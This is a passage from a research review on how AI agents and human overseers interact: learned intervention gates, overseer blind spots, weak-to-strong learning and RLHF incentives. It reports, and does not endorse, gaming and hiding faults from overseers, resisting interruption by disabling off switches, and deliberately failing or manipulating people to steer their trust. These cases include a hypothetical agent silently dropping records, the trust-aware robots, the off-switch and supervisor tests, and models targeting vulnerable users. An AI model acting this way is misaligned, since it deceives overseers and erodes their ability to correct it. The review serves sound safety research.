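where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds, 166 observations and 120 catastrophes come to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that good would take 110 days. For a game with many rooms, such as Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate at least a year.

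Intervention models for AI agents have the same problem. As agents improve, it takes more live oversight to learn about each remaining kind of fault, which makes planted or simulated faults more attractive. Roboticists have nevertheless kept developing intervention models. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned system that decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to return control, with a human as a safety backstop.

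### When people's decisions train the model that advises them

In the Atari experiments, the humans decided without help from the Blocker. But once a gate or an adviser is in use, it influences the decisions that train its successor. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies this loop. In one example, a healthcare company trains a model on doctors' diagnoses, shows the doctors the model's suggestions, and then trains the next model on what they decide. Some diagnoses are wrong, but checking them all would cost too much, so the company measures only how well its model agrees with its doctors.

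In ordinary performative prediction, the model changes the outcome. Here the patient's disease stays the same whatever anyone predicts, and only the quality of the labels changes. Let $u_t$ be the quality of the model's suggestions in round $t$, measured against the truth, and let $\Delta(u)$ be the quality of people's decisions when they see suggestions of quality $u$. If the next model matches those decisions perfectly, then

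$$u_{t+1} = \Delta(u_t)$$

Each model is better than the last if people improve on the suggestions, and worse if the suggestions lead people to do worse than the model. Either way, the process stops where $\Delta(u) = u$. There can be several such points, some much better than others, and the company can't tell which one the process has reached, because the model agrees perfectly with the people at all of them.

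The experiment estimated $\Delta$ for a real task, the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable selection that stayed under a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so every decision could be scored against it. Of the 1,408 people who completed ten problems each, 119 had broken the rules by reloading the page or going back, which left 1,289. Of these, 776 saw suggestions from one of six models. Each model's suggestions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

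| Suggestions | Average value of the suggestions | Average value of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People improved a great deal on the weakest model, but their improvement on the strongest was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore estimate that a company starting anywhere between 72% and 92% would end up near 92%. That is slightly better than people managed by themselves, which suggests that the loop need not go wrong. But the company would still miss 8% of the value, and without the correct answers it wouldn't know it was missing anything.

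People also sometimes submitted an answer worth less than the suggestion, even though the screen showed both values. If they had always chosen the better of the two, the process would have settled at a higher level. Among people without suggestions, bonuses of 2, 10 or 20 pence per percentage point above 70% made no detectable difference.

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of retraining each one on the previous participants' answers, which would have required running one experiment after another. They joined the six measured points with straight lines to approximate $\Delta$. They say that models trained on human decisions would be unlikely to follow the same path, and that the assumption of perfect learning probably won't hold in practice.

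For intervention models, the more important difference is probably the kind of mistake each model makes. A model trained on optimal solutions makes mistakes of its own, which a person may well spot, but a model trained on people's decisions will tend to make the mistakes that people make, which they are worse at spotting. People might therefore correct one model but not the other, even if both have the same average quality. The inconspicuous faults in the thousand-action example are the extreme case, because the overseer and a model trained on the overseer's decisions would both miss them all.

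### How a model can outdo its overseer

A model trained on flawed decisions doesn't have to copy every flaw. Suppose an overseer knows that a certain kind of command is dangerous but stops only 70% of these commands, because their attention lapses at random. A model trained on several hundred of these decisions will forecast a 70% chance of a stop for each such command. If the gate blocks anything above 50%, it will block them all, including the 30% that the overseer would have let through.

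The model's forecasts can help catch even a fault that the overseer seldom notices. In the thousand-action example, the overseer stopped 6 of 960 harmless actions, or about 0.6%. If they stopped some kind of subtle fault 5% of the time, its forecast would be eight times that of harmless actions, and a gate with a low enough cut-off could catch it. This requires plenty of data and a model that can recognise the faults as one kind. But if the fault is a true blind spot, which the overseer never stops, its forecast is lower than that of harmless actions, and no cut-off can catch it without also catching them.

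Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* studies this question by using a weak model as the overseer. In work first released in 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) recount in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* that the strong "student" often outperformed its weak "teacher". Theorists have since worked out which of the teacher's errors the student keeps.

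Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for squared error and a simple class of linear students. Split the teacher's error into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student is able to represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it isn't. Let $A$ be the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Then

$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2$$

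The student has a lower error than the teacher if $\|e_{\perp}\|^2$ is greater than $A$. It inherits $e_{\parallel}$ in full, however much data it gets. In one example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the larger error.

Applied loosely to overseers, this explains why blind spots are harder to remove than lapses. An overseer's lapses in attention have little to do with the command on the screen, so a model given only the command can't represent them and averages them out. But a blind spot depends on the command. If an overseer approves any script that runs without an error message, that rule is easy to learn, and a capable model will learn it very well. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another linear setting, in which the student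 filters out the teacher's random noise but the teacher's blind spots limit the student's performance.

A model can also learn to predict the effects of an overseer's fatigue if it has the information to do so. Guo and colleagues' models receive the history of the session, and a model of that kind could learn that overseers stop fewer commands after the fiftieth request. A developer could then run the model on a late command as if it had come at the start of a session. The forecast would estimate what the overseer would do when fresh, provided the log contains enough comparable commands from early in sessions.

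A model that improves on its overseer has to disagree with the overseer in some cases. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises a result by Charikar and colleagues in which the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the amount by which the two disagree, apart from a correction term. A developer who scores a gate by its agreement with overseers therefore lowers its score in the cases where it may have been more accurate than they were. Disagreement doesn't prove improvement, though, because the correction term can be large and a bad model also disagrees.

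The mix of cases matters as well. Liu and colleagues consider a teacher that learned from data in which some group of cases was rare, then labels new data in which the group's share may differ. Their theory predicts that a student with enough labels always beats the teacher if the share is the same in both datasets, but may fail to improve however many labels it gets if the shares differ. A gate could easily create such a mismatch, because an overseer whose experience comes from ordinary work has to label a selection of unusual actions. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about helped consistently on image benchmarks. If the teacher has a blind spot, though, the student may be confident about those cases because the teacher labeled them so consistently.

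Adding more overseers helps when they have different blind spots, but Li and Cai show that disagreement among teachers can't reveal an error they all share. If every teacher's label is too low by the same amount, the labels look the same as they would if the truth were lower and the teachers were right. A developer can tell these situations apart only with labels from a more reliable source, but may not need many of them. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed to choose how much to trust each teacher depends on how many teachers there are and how much about them is still unresolved, not on how complicated the student is.

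### Modelling the overseer's mistakes

Some researchers explicitly model the limits of an overseer or an agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) focuses on the agent's blind spots. In one test, an agent learned to catch falling fruit in a simulator where all the fruit was good. It then moved to a version with some bad fruit, which it couldn't tell apart from the good. A second model had to learn where the agent was likely to go wrong, using feedback from a program that always correctly identified acceptable actions.

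When the program watched the agent play and interrupted bad moves, with silence counting as approval, the model scored an F1 of 0.46 on situations it hadn't seen. When the program instead judged the agent's action in randomly chosen situations, the model scored 0.99. With a more lenient program, which flagged only serious mistakes, the model scored 0.52 with interruptions and 0.70 with random checks. The program's judgments were perfect under both methods, so the gap comes from which situations were labeled. The researchers considered random checks unrealistic because people naturally give feedback while the agent is acting. Random checks are easy with a coding agent, though, because a developer can pick any action from the log.

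The method also marks a situation as a blind spot after a single unacceptable action, but it doesn't take many acceptable actions as proof that the situation is safe, because situations that look identical to the agent may differ in a way it can't detect. A developer could likewise avoid treating repeated approvals as proof of safety.

A follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), dropped the assumption of a perfect helper. Its driving agent had trained in a simulator without ambulances, while the human had demonstrated driving only on roads without trucks. The method compares what each would do. The agent is assumed to be right about everything in its simulator, so a much worse choice by the human there points to a human blind spot. On the human's roads, a disagreement points to an agent blind spot if the human is responding to something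 the agent has learned to ignore, such as an ambulance. Otherwise, the method treats the disagreement as a random human error.

Control then goes to the agent or the human, whichever is less likely to be in a blind spot. This did almost as well as the best possible switching rule. But the "human" was another trained program, and the method needs a setting in which the agent is known to be right. It also assumes that the agent and the human share no blind spots, which is a serious limitation for coding agents because they learned much of what they know from code and explanations that people wrote.

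Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead ask what the person believed they were approving. They cite a well-known case in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and people who thought it was grasping the ball rewarded it. If the developer knows what they believed, the feedback still shows that people value grasping, and the developer can credit it to grasping instead of hovering.

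Their model describes behaviour by a list of features. Let $\lambda$ be the features that an action really has, $\epsilon$ the features that the overseer believes it has, and $R$ the value the overseer places on each feature. Then

$$\text{feedback} = \langle \epsilon, R \rangle \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = \langle \lambda, R \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. A developer who knows $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ can use the feedback to work out $R$, and then use $R$ to calculate the true value.

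An invented example has two features, "finishes the task" and "loses records". An overseer approves a script that silently drops records. They believe its features are $(1, 0)$ and give it a score of 1, but its real features are $(1, 1)$. Another script also drops some records but prints a warning, so the overseer correctly believes its features are $(1, 1)$ and gives it a score of −4. The developer can infer from the two scores that finishing the task is worth 1 and losing records is worth −5, so the first script deserved −4 as well.

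The developer couldn't have done this without the second case. If the overseer never believes that any script loses records, their feedback doesn't show how much they would mind lost records. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves unknown the *ambiguity*. They prove that it disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour can be written as weighted sums of features that the overseer has believed in at some point. So the overseer can sometimes miss a fault, as long as they recognise something like it in at least one case.

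This is probably the most promising way to handle blind spots, because it separates what people want from what they can see. But it requires the developer to know both what the overseer believed and what the action actually did, and anyone with a reliable detector for lost records could connect it to the gate instead. The method is most useful when a detector exists but nobody knows how much overseers care about what it finds. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could help to represent people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

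### Scoring the model on what overseers missed

A developer can test whether a gate has learned what is wrong by running it on faults that overseers missed and later events confirmed. Coding agents' work leaves plenty of evidence of such faults, including failed tests, reversed changes, incident reports and files restored from backup. The developer would trace each confirmed fault to the action that caused it, keep the actions that nobody stopped, and check which of them the gate would flag. The training data must not have included any of these faults with a corrected label.

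A model that reproduced every decision of the overseer would score zero on this test, despite its perfect agreement. Scores should be compared with chance. In the thousand-action example, a gate that sent a random tenth of all actions for review would catch 2 of the 20 missed faults on average. If a gate caught 10 while still sending a tenth, it would have learned something that the overseer's decisions alone didn't show.

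It would help to report the results separately for each reason a fault got through. A gate has corrected for inattention if it flags a fault that a rested overseer recognises on a second look. If it flags one that several rested overseers approve again, it has detected something they cannot. For faults the gate never sent to the overseer, the developer would have to test a new version, since the old one has already missed them.

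Anthropic's August experiment comes close to this test for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers approved. But those commands were plainly dangerous, so the testers probably missed most of them through inattention, not because they couldn't recognise the danger. A model can also recognise a danger and still allow it, as auto mode did when it misread what users had consented to. There is less evidence for models that do predict overseers, because neither Guo and colleagues nor Shukla and colleagues measured how often their gates would catch faults that overseers missed.

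The test has its own selection problem, because a blocked action has no outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem in forecasting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery is observed. The researchers use standard measures for cases where the outcome is certain and experts' estimates for the rest, because a score based only on observed outcomes can be misleading. Many software actions allow a better option, because a developer can run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the system, as Caper does, and see what it would have changed.

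Confirmed faults will also be scarce. A developer needs around 100 of them to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, what share a gate flags. If every 1,000 actions include 20 faults that run, and all of those are discovered, collecting 100 takes 5,000 actions. If only one in ten is discovered, it takes 50,000. The discovered faults will also tend to be the more obvious ones, such as a crashed service. A script that drops a few records may go unnoticed until someone audits the accounts a year later, so the developer should keep the old logs and score the gate again when such faults are found.

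## What happens when the agent acts on its forecast

In most of the systems described so far, a gate uses the forecast, and the agent that proposes actions doesn't plan around it. PlowPilot, for example, uses its forecast only to decide when to prompt the user. An agent that uses the same forecast to choose its actions can behave very differently.

Suppose a coding agent has to move customer records into a new table, and some of the records don't fit. It can ask the overseer what to do with them, or it can run a script that silently drops them. It forecasts a 60% chance that the overseer will correct its plan if it asks, and a 5% chance that the overseer will step in if it runs the script. These forecasts may be exactly right, and they do no harm if the agent only reports them. But if the agent chooses the action less likely to prompt an intervention, it will run the script and drop the records.

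### What a penalty for each intervention rewards

A developer might train the agent by giving it 1 point for finishing the task and subtracting $c$ points for each intervention. If both actions finish the task, the agent earns $1 - 0.6c$ points on average by asking and $1 - 0.05c$ by using the script, so the script scores higher for any positive $c$.

The developer can correct this by also subtracting $L$ points for each fault that runs. Let $p_a$ be the chance of an intervention if the agent asks and $p_f$ the chance if it runs the faulty script. If asking always saves the records, it scores higher when

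$$L(1-p_f) > c\,(p_a - p_f)$$

With the numbers above, $L$ must exceed about $0.58c$. That charge is modest if the developer can apply it to every fault, but if the developer discovers only one hidden fault in ten, the charge for each discovered fault must be ten times as large.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots using only a penalty for interventions as the reward, and it worked well. Their algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. They argue that people can often recognise a mistake that they couldn't correct well themselves. For example, a safety driver braking hard just before a collision is not a good example of how to drive, but the need to brake shows that the car should have avoided the situation.

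A program played the overseer in the simulations. It used a separate estimate of each action's value to compare its own action with the robot's. It had a 95% chance of intervening if its own action was better by a set margin, and a 5% chance otherwise. The table shows the results with the least skilled experts, on a scale where a good reference expert scores 100.

| Task and expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
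|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

The robots far surpassed their experts because they learned from when the expert stepped in, whereas HG-DAgger copies what the expert does next. RLIF also started with a small amount of earlier data, which may explain why random interventions didn't fail completely. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

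The simulated overseer stepped in on 95% of the clearly worse actions, whereas the overseer in the script example steps in on 5% of the faulty ones. Luo and colleagues say that their method requires interventions to coincide with bad actions, and the robots did worse when they made the overseer's estimate of value less accurate. A person watching a robot can see that a peg has missed its hole, but when the overseer can't see the fault, the same penalty gives the agent an incentive to conceal it.

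### Robots that plan around trust

An agent can also plan several steps ahead to change how the overseer will respond. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it and chooses its actions accordingly. The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

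| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this scoring, a person should leave the glass to the robot only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, but risks nothing by leaving it a bottle. The researchers fitted their model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people who trusted the robot more intervened less, especially for the glass. Including trust in the model only slightly improved its fit to people's choices.

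The researchers then compared two robots. One ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most. The other started with the bottles and took the glass last. Among 201 people online, the second approach reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass were 71% lower.

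In these experiments the robot never failed, so people who stepped in less were making better decisions. Handling the easy objects first would presumably also increase people's trust in a robot that breaks glasses. Whether a robot uses its model of trust in this way depends on its objective. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so letting it move the glass was worth −7.8 points on average. They also let it fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle. The robot tried the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

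The robot's objective penalized broken glass, which gave it a reason to get the person to intervene. If the objective had penalized interventions instead, the same model of trust would have helped the robot move the glass without the person intervening. Even with the benign objective, the robot's behavior misleads people about how well it handles bottles. Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm had no way to speak. A coding agent, however, can write that its next step is likely to fail.

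*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows that a robot can benefit from a person's distrust. In the paper's simulation, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Bad advice lowers the person's trust more than good advice raises it. The paper compares two models of a person with low trust. In the "disuse" model, the person ignores the robot and relies on earlier intelligence reports. In the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

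A robot can steer a person who reliably does the opposite of what it recommends as easily as one who obeys. When trust was low, the robot therefore recommended the opposite of the action it calculated to be best. This lowered trust further and made the person even easier to steer. The robot had no such incentive when a distrustful person ignored its recommendations instead (disuse).

To correct this, the researchers added a bonus for gaining trust and made the bonus smaller at each successive site. The table shows average scores over 10,000 runs for a robot with accurate sensors that assumes reverse psychology and starts with low trust. Scores closer to zero are better.

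| What the person really does when trust is low | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite, as the robot assumes | −768 | −833 |
| Ignores the robot | −809 | −763 |

The bonus lowered the score by 65 points if the robot was right about the person and raised it by 46 if the robot was wrong. When trust started high, the bonus made almost no difference. The simulation involved no people, and few overseers are likely to do the opposite of what they are told for long. But it shows that an agent can steer anyone whose responses it can predict, whether or not they trust it. An overseer who approves anything that comes with a cheerful summary is just as predictable, and a bonus for trust would only encourage the agent to write more cheerful summaries.

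### Why the learning rule matters

An agent can learn to avoid interventions even when its reward includes no explicit penalty for them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Going out therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

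Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward $r$ plus the value of the next situation $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, calculate that value differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{taken}})$$

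Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action taken next. Suppose the shutdown counts as an action that a person forces on the robot. Q-learning still values going outside as if the robot will carry on with its work, while Sarsa learns that going outside tends to end in a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning ends up behaving as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They also show that Sarsa gains the same property if its updates use the action it would have chosen itself.

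Their proofs assume that the designers chose the right reward and that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. The second condition means interruptions can't be certain from the start, though their probability may approach 1 over time. That would be hard to accept if an uninterrupted action could destroy a database.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms in a small test with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. In the simulation, it earns 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for doing the task properly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how it would behave in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task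 and the agent loses 3 points.

| Algorithm | Where it works | What it would do in the simulation | What it tries in reality | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa with its own next action | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behave properly | Exploit | 3 |

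Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies vary a whole policy and favour the versions that earn more in total, so a policy that passes the supervisor's check and then exploits the flaw counts as an improvement. Ordinary Sarsa avoids the place where the supervisor checks. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable, because with either one the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed.

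An agent that ignores interventions may also ignore things that impair it. In another test, the agent can disable its own off switch, and in a third it can drink whisky, which makes its later moves erratic. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored anything that would change their actions later. The two that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. A developer can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating drunkenness as part of the environment and the switch as an outside override, but has to know in advance which effects to treat in which way.

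These results offer limited reassurance about language-model agents. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which make high-scoring sequences of actions more likely. In that respect, these methods seem closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. Even a suitable learning rule helps only if interventions change the agent's actions but not its reward. Luo and colleagues made the intervention part of the reward, so any competent algorithm will learn to avoid it.

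### When the agent and the overseer share an objective

Acting on a forecast is much less worrying if the agent loses as much from a fault as the overseer does. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies this case. A fixed model proposes each action, and a separate policy decides whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask". At the same time, the human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee".

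| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Human can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati impose this limit to represent situations where forcing an intervention is impractical, so safety depends entirely on whether the agent chooses to ask.

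Their first theorem applies to games with a shared *potential*, a single quantity $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes policy. If the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation, the changes in expected reward are

$$\Delta V_{\text{agent}} = \Delta\Phi \qquad\qquad \Delta V_{\text{human}} = \Delta\Phi + \Delta U_{\text{human}}$$

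where $U_{\text{human}}$ is the part of the human's reward that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem also assumes that this part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, which rules out humans who benefit from being asked for its own sake. If the switch benefits the agent, $\Delta\Phi$ is positive, so the human can't be worse off.

Bainbridge's argument about skill is a reason to doubt the second assumption. If answering requests keeps overseers in practice, they benefit from being asked, so an agent could gain by asking less while its overseer loses.

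The second theorem assumes that both players receive the same reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight. With that pair, neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing only their own policy, unless the change allows unsafe actions.

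This shared reward penalizes an unsafe action whether or not anyone notices it, as $L$ does in the script example. This removes the advantage of hiding a fault, but the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation.

The second theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the safe pair. If the human never oversees, asking lowers the agent's payoff without changing what happens, so the agent should always play. If the agent always plays, overseeing lowers the human's payoff and also has no effect, so the human should always trust. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and every unsafe action goes ahead.

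Two players who experiment a little can easily escape this trap if the penalty is large. In a grid test, the agent receives a penalty of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking. If a step would certainly end in lava, asking has the higher expected reward when the chance that the human oversees is above 0.2%, ignoring later steps. Entries into lava fell to zero in training. But if a real overseer has stopped reading requests altogether, the agent has no reason to keep asking.

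The larger experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a trading account. In one, the user asks it to place a first trade without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. One copy of Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter language model, played the agent, and another played the human. Each learned separately from the shared reward. The results below come from 30 scenarios held back for testing, over ten training runs.

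| Kind of step | Agent asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

An agent can evidently learn to ask selectively without exchanging messages with its overseer about when to ask. But the conditions were close to ideal. The scenarios specified which steps were risky and how much harm each could cause, and a step was always safe if the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw. The simulated human never got tired or missed a fault it was looking at. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people for future work.

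### Language models trained on approval

Developers train many language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People typically rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore pushes the language model to act on the reward model's forecast of what people will approve.

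The best-known evidence that RLHF makes models misleading has not held up well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming problems.

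Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game, which may explain much of the result. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They also point out that the programming experiment rewarded passing each program's two easiest tests, so it didn't train on human approval. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic. The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, so the disagreement is about whether this study demonstrated it.

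*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) provides evidence more relevant to forecasts of a particular overseer. Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see almost nothing wrong.

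In one environment, the prompt helped the model find its targets. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reuses some of the same environments, reports that this prompt described vulnerable users as insecure and easily persuaded. The study also concludes that safety training can increase or decrease harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed.

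*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) tested what happens when the model can't see who is vulnerable. Training again led the model to target vulnerable people when their traits were visible. When goals were hidden, the model couldn't single anyone out and became more willing to endorse everyone, including people at fault. The study describes hidden goals as the normal case when developers train models for empathy.

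A coding agent often has information about its particular overseer. Hedwig, for example, gives its language model the developer's relevant past corrections, and other agents can read the whole session. If training also rewards approval, an agent could learn to take more care with a strict reviewer than with a hurried one. The training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe could then run separately for each overseer, and it would be worst for those who check least.

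Better reward models wouldn't solve this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery to people's preferences themselves, in an analysis that assumes a reward model with unlimited data. If people prefer answers that agree with them, an agent acting on a perfect forecast of their preferences will have the same bias.

### Removing the incentive, and what it costs

One proposal is to score a forecast only when nobody acts on it. The developer could choose 5% of actions at random, hide their forecasts from the agent, the gate and the overseer, and send these actions for ordinary review. If the forecasting model trains only on those cases, it can't improve its score by influencing the overseer's answer. However, this method produces data slowly. If the overseer intervenes on 3% of actions, the agent has to take about 67,000 actions to produce 100 usable interventions, and the overseer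 has to review more than 3,300 of them.

Hiding a forecast from the overseer doesn't undo the effect earlier forecasts had on the overseer's habits. The developer also has to score each forecast only on the case it predicts, because a model that gets credit for later accuracy could still gain by making its overseer more predictable. Even when a forecast is honest, the agent may not use it honestly, and the agent with the script can misuse a perfectly trained forecast.

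Developers therefore also need to change what the agent gains by acting on the forecast. Orseau and Armstrong mention Armstrong's earlier idea of giving the agent a compensating reward that cancels the effect of an interruption. In the script example, both actions would then earn 1 point. The agent would have no reason to avoid the overseer but also no reason to ask, and it would choose the script again if asking took even a little extra effort. Developers who use compensation therefore also need to add some penalty for faults.

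Another option is to give the agent no credit for changing how the overseer responds later. This could lead people to intervene when they don't need to, as they did with Chen and colleagues' first robot. That robot ignored trust and made no attempt to influence anyone, and people kept stopping it from moving a glass that it could have moved safely. An agent that gets no credit for any influence also gets none for earning trust honestly, and a rule that allowed only honest influence would need a way to distinguish it from other kinds.

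*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* considers reducing flattery by penalizing agreement directly. This is fairly simple with a reliable detector, but the study doesn't settle whether the penalty would sacrifice the other benefits of learning from preferences. Feedback from written rules or other models can also avoid some human biases.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the model's sensitivity to its evaluator. During training, the model sees a label that indicates how strict the evaluator is. After training, developers can give it a label for a stricter evaluator. In one experiment, this reduced the average false-positive rate, a measure of flattery, from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. A developer would need some examples with reliably correct labels to tell whether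 a run had worked.

Penalizing the agent for the faults themselves remains the most direct remedy, and the Oversight Game depends on it. This requires finding the faults. Tests, audits and trial runs in isolated copies can find many of them, but an agent trained with this penalty still has an incentive to prefer the faults these checks miss.

### An experiment to separate influence from prediction

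Researchers can't tell from a drop in interventions whether an agent is shaping its overseer, because an agent that only predicts its overseer well may produce the same drop. They would have to find out whether the overseer has changed and whether the agent acted in order to cause that change.

To test whether an agent that acts on its forecast changes how its overseers judge, researchers could randomly assign overseers to two versions of an agent with the same forecasting model. One version would use the forecast to choose its actions, and the other would only record it. After three months, all the overseers would judge the same set of actions, some of them faulty, written in advance by someone else. If the overseers of the version that used its forecast miss more faults, the agent's choices have changed how they judge. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss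 rates of 40% and 30%, each group would have to make about 350 judgments of faulty actions. If each person judges ten faulty actions, each group needs at least 35 people.

The second question is easier to study with simulated overseers, because researchers can erase their memories. They would train one agent with an overseer that remembers the whole session and another with an overseer that resets after every request. Both agents would keep their own records, so both could learn what their overseer is like, but only the first could gain by changing it. The researchers would then start both agents in the same situation. If only the first agent starts with several easy requests and saves a doubtful one for later, it has learned to do so for the effect on the overseer.

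Keeping the agent's records intact matters because an early action can also gather information, as when Chen and colleagues' robot reached for the can to find out how much the person trusted it. Simulated overseers may be swayed by different things than people are, so the researchers should then run the first experiment with the agent that learned to influence. They should also measure how many harmless actions people stop, because an agent that shows its overseer real evidence of its competence will also change the overseer, for the better.
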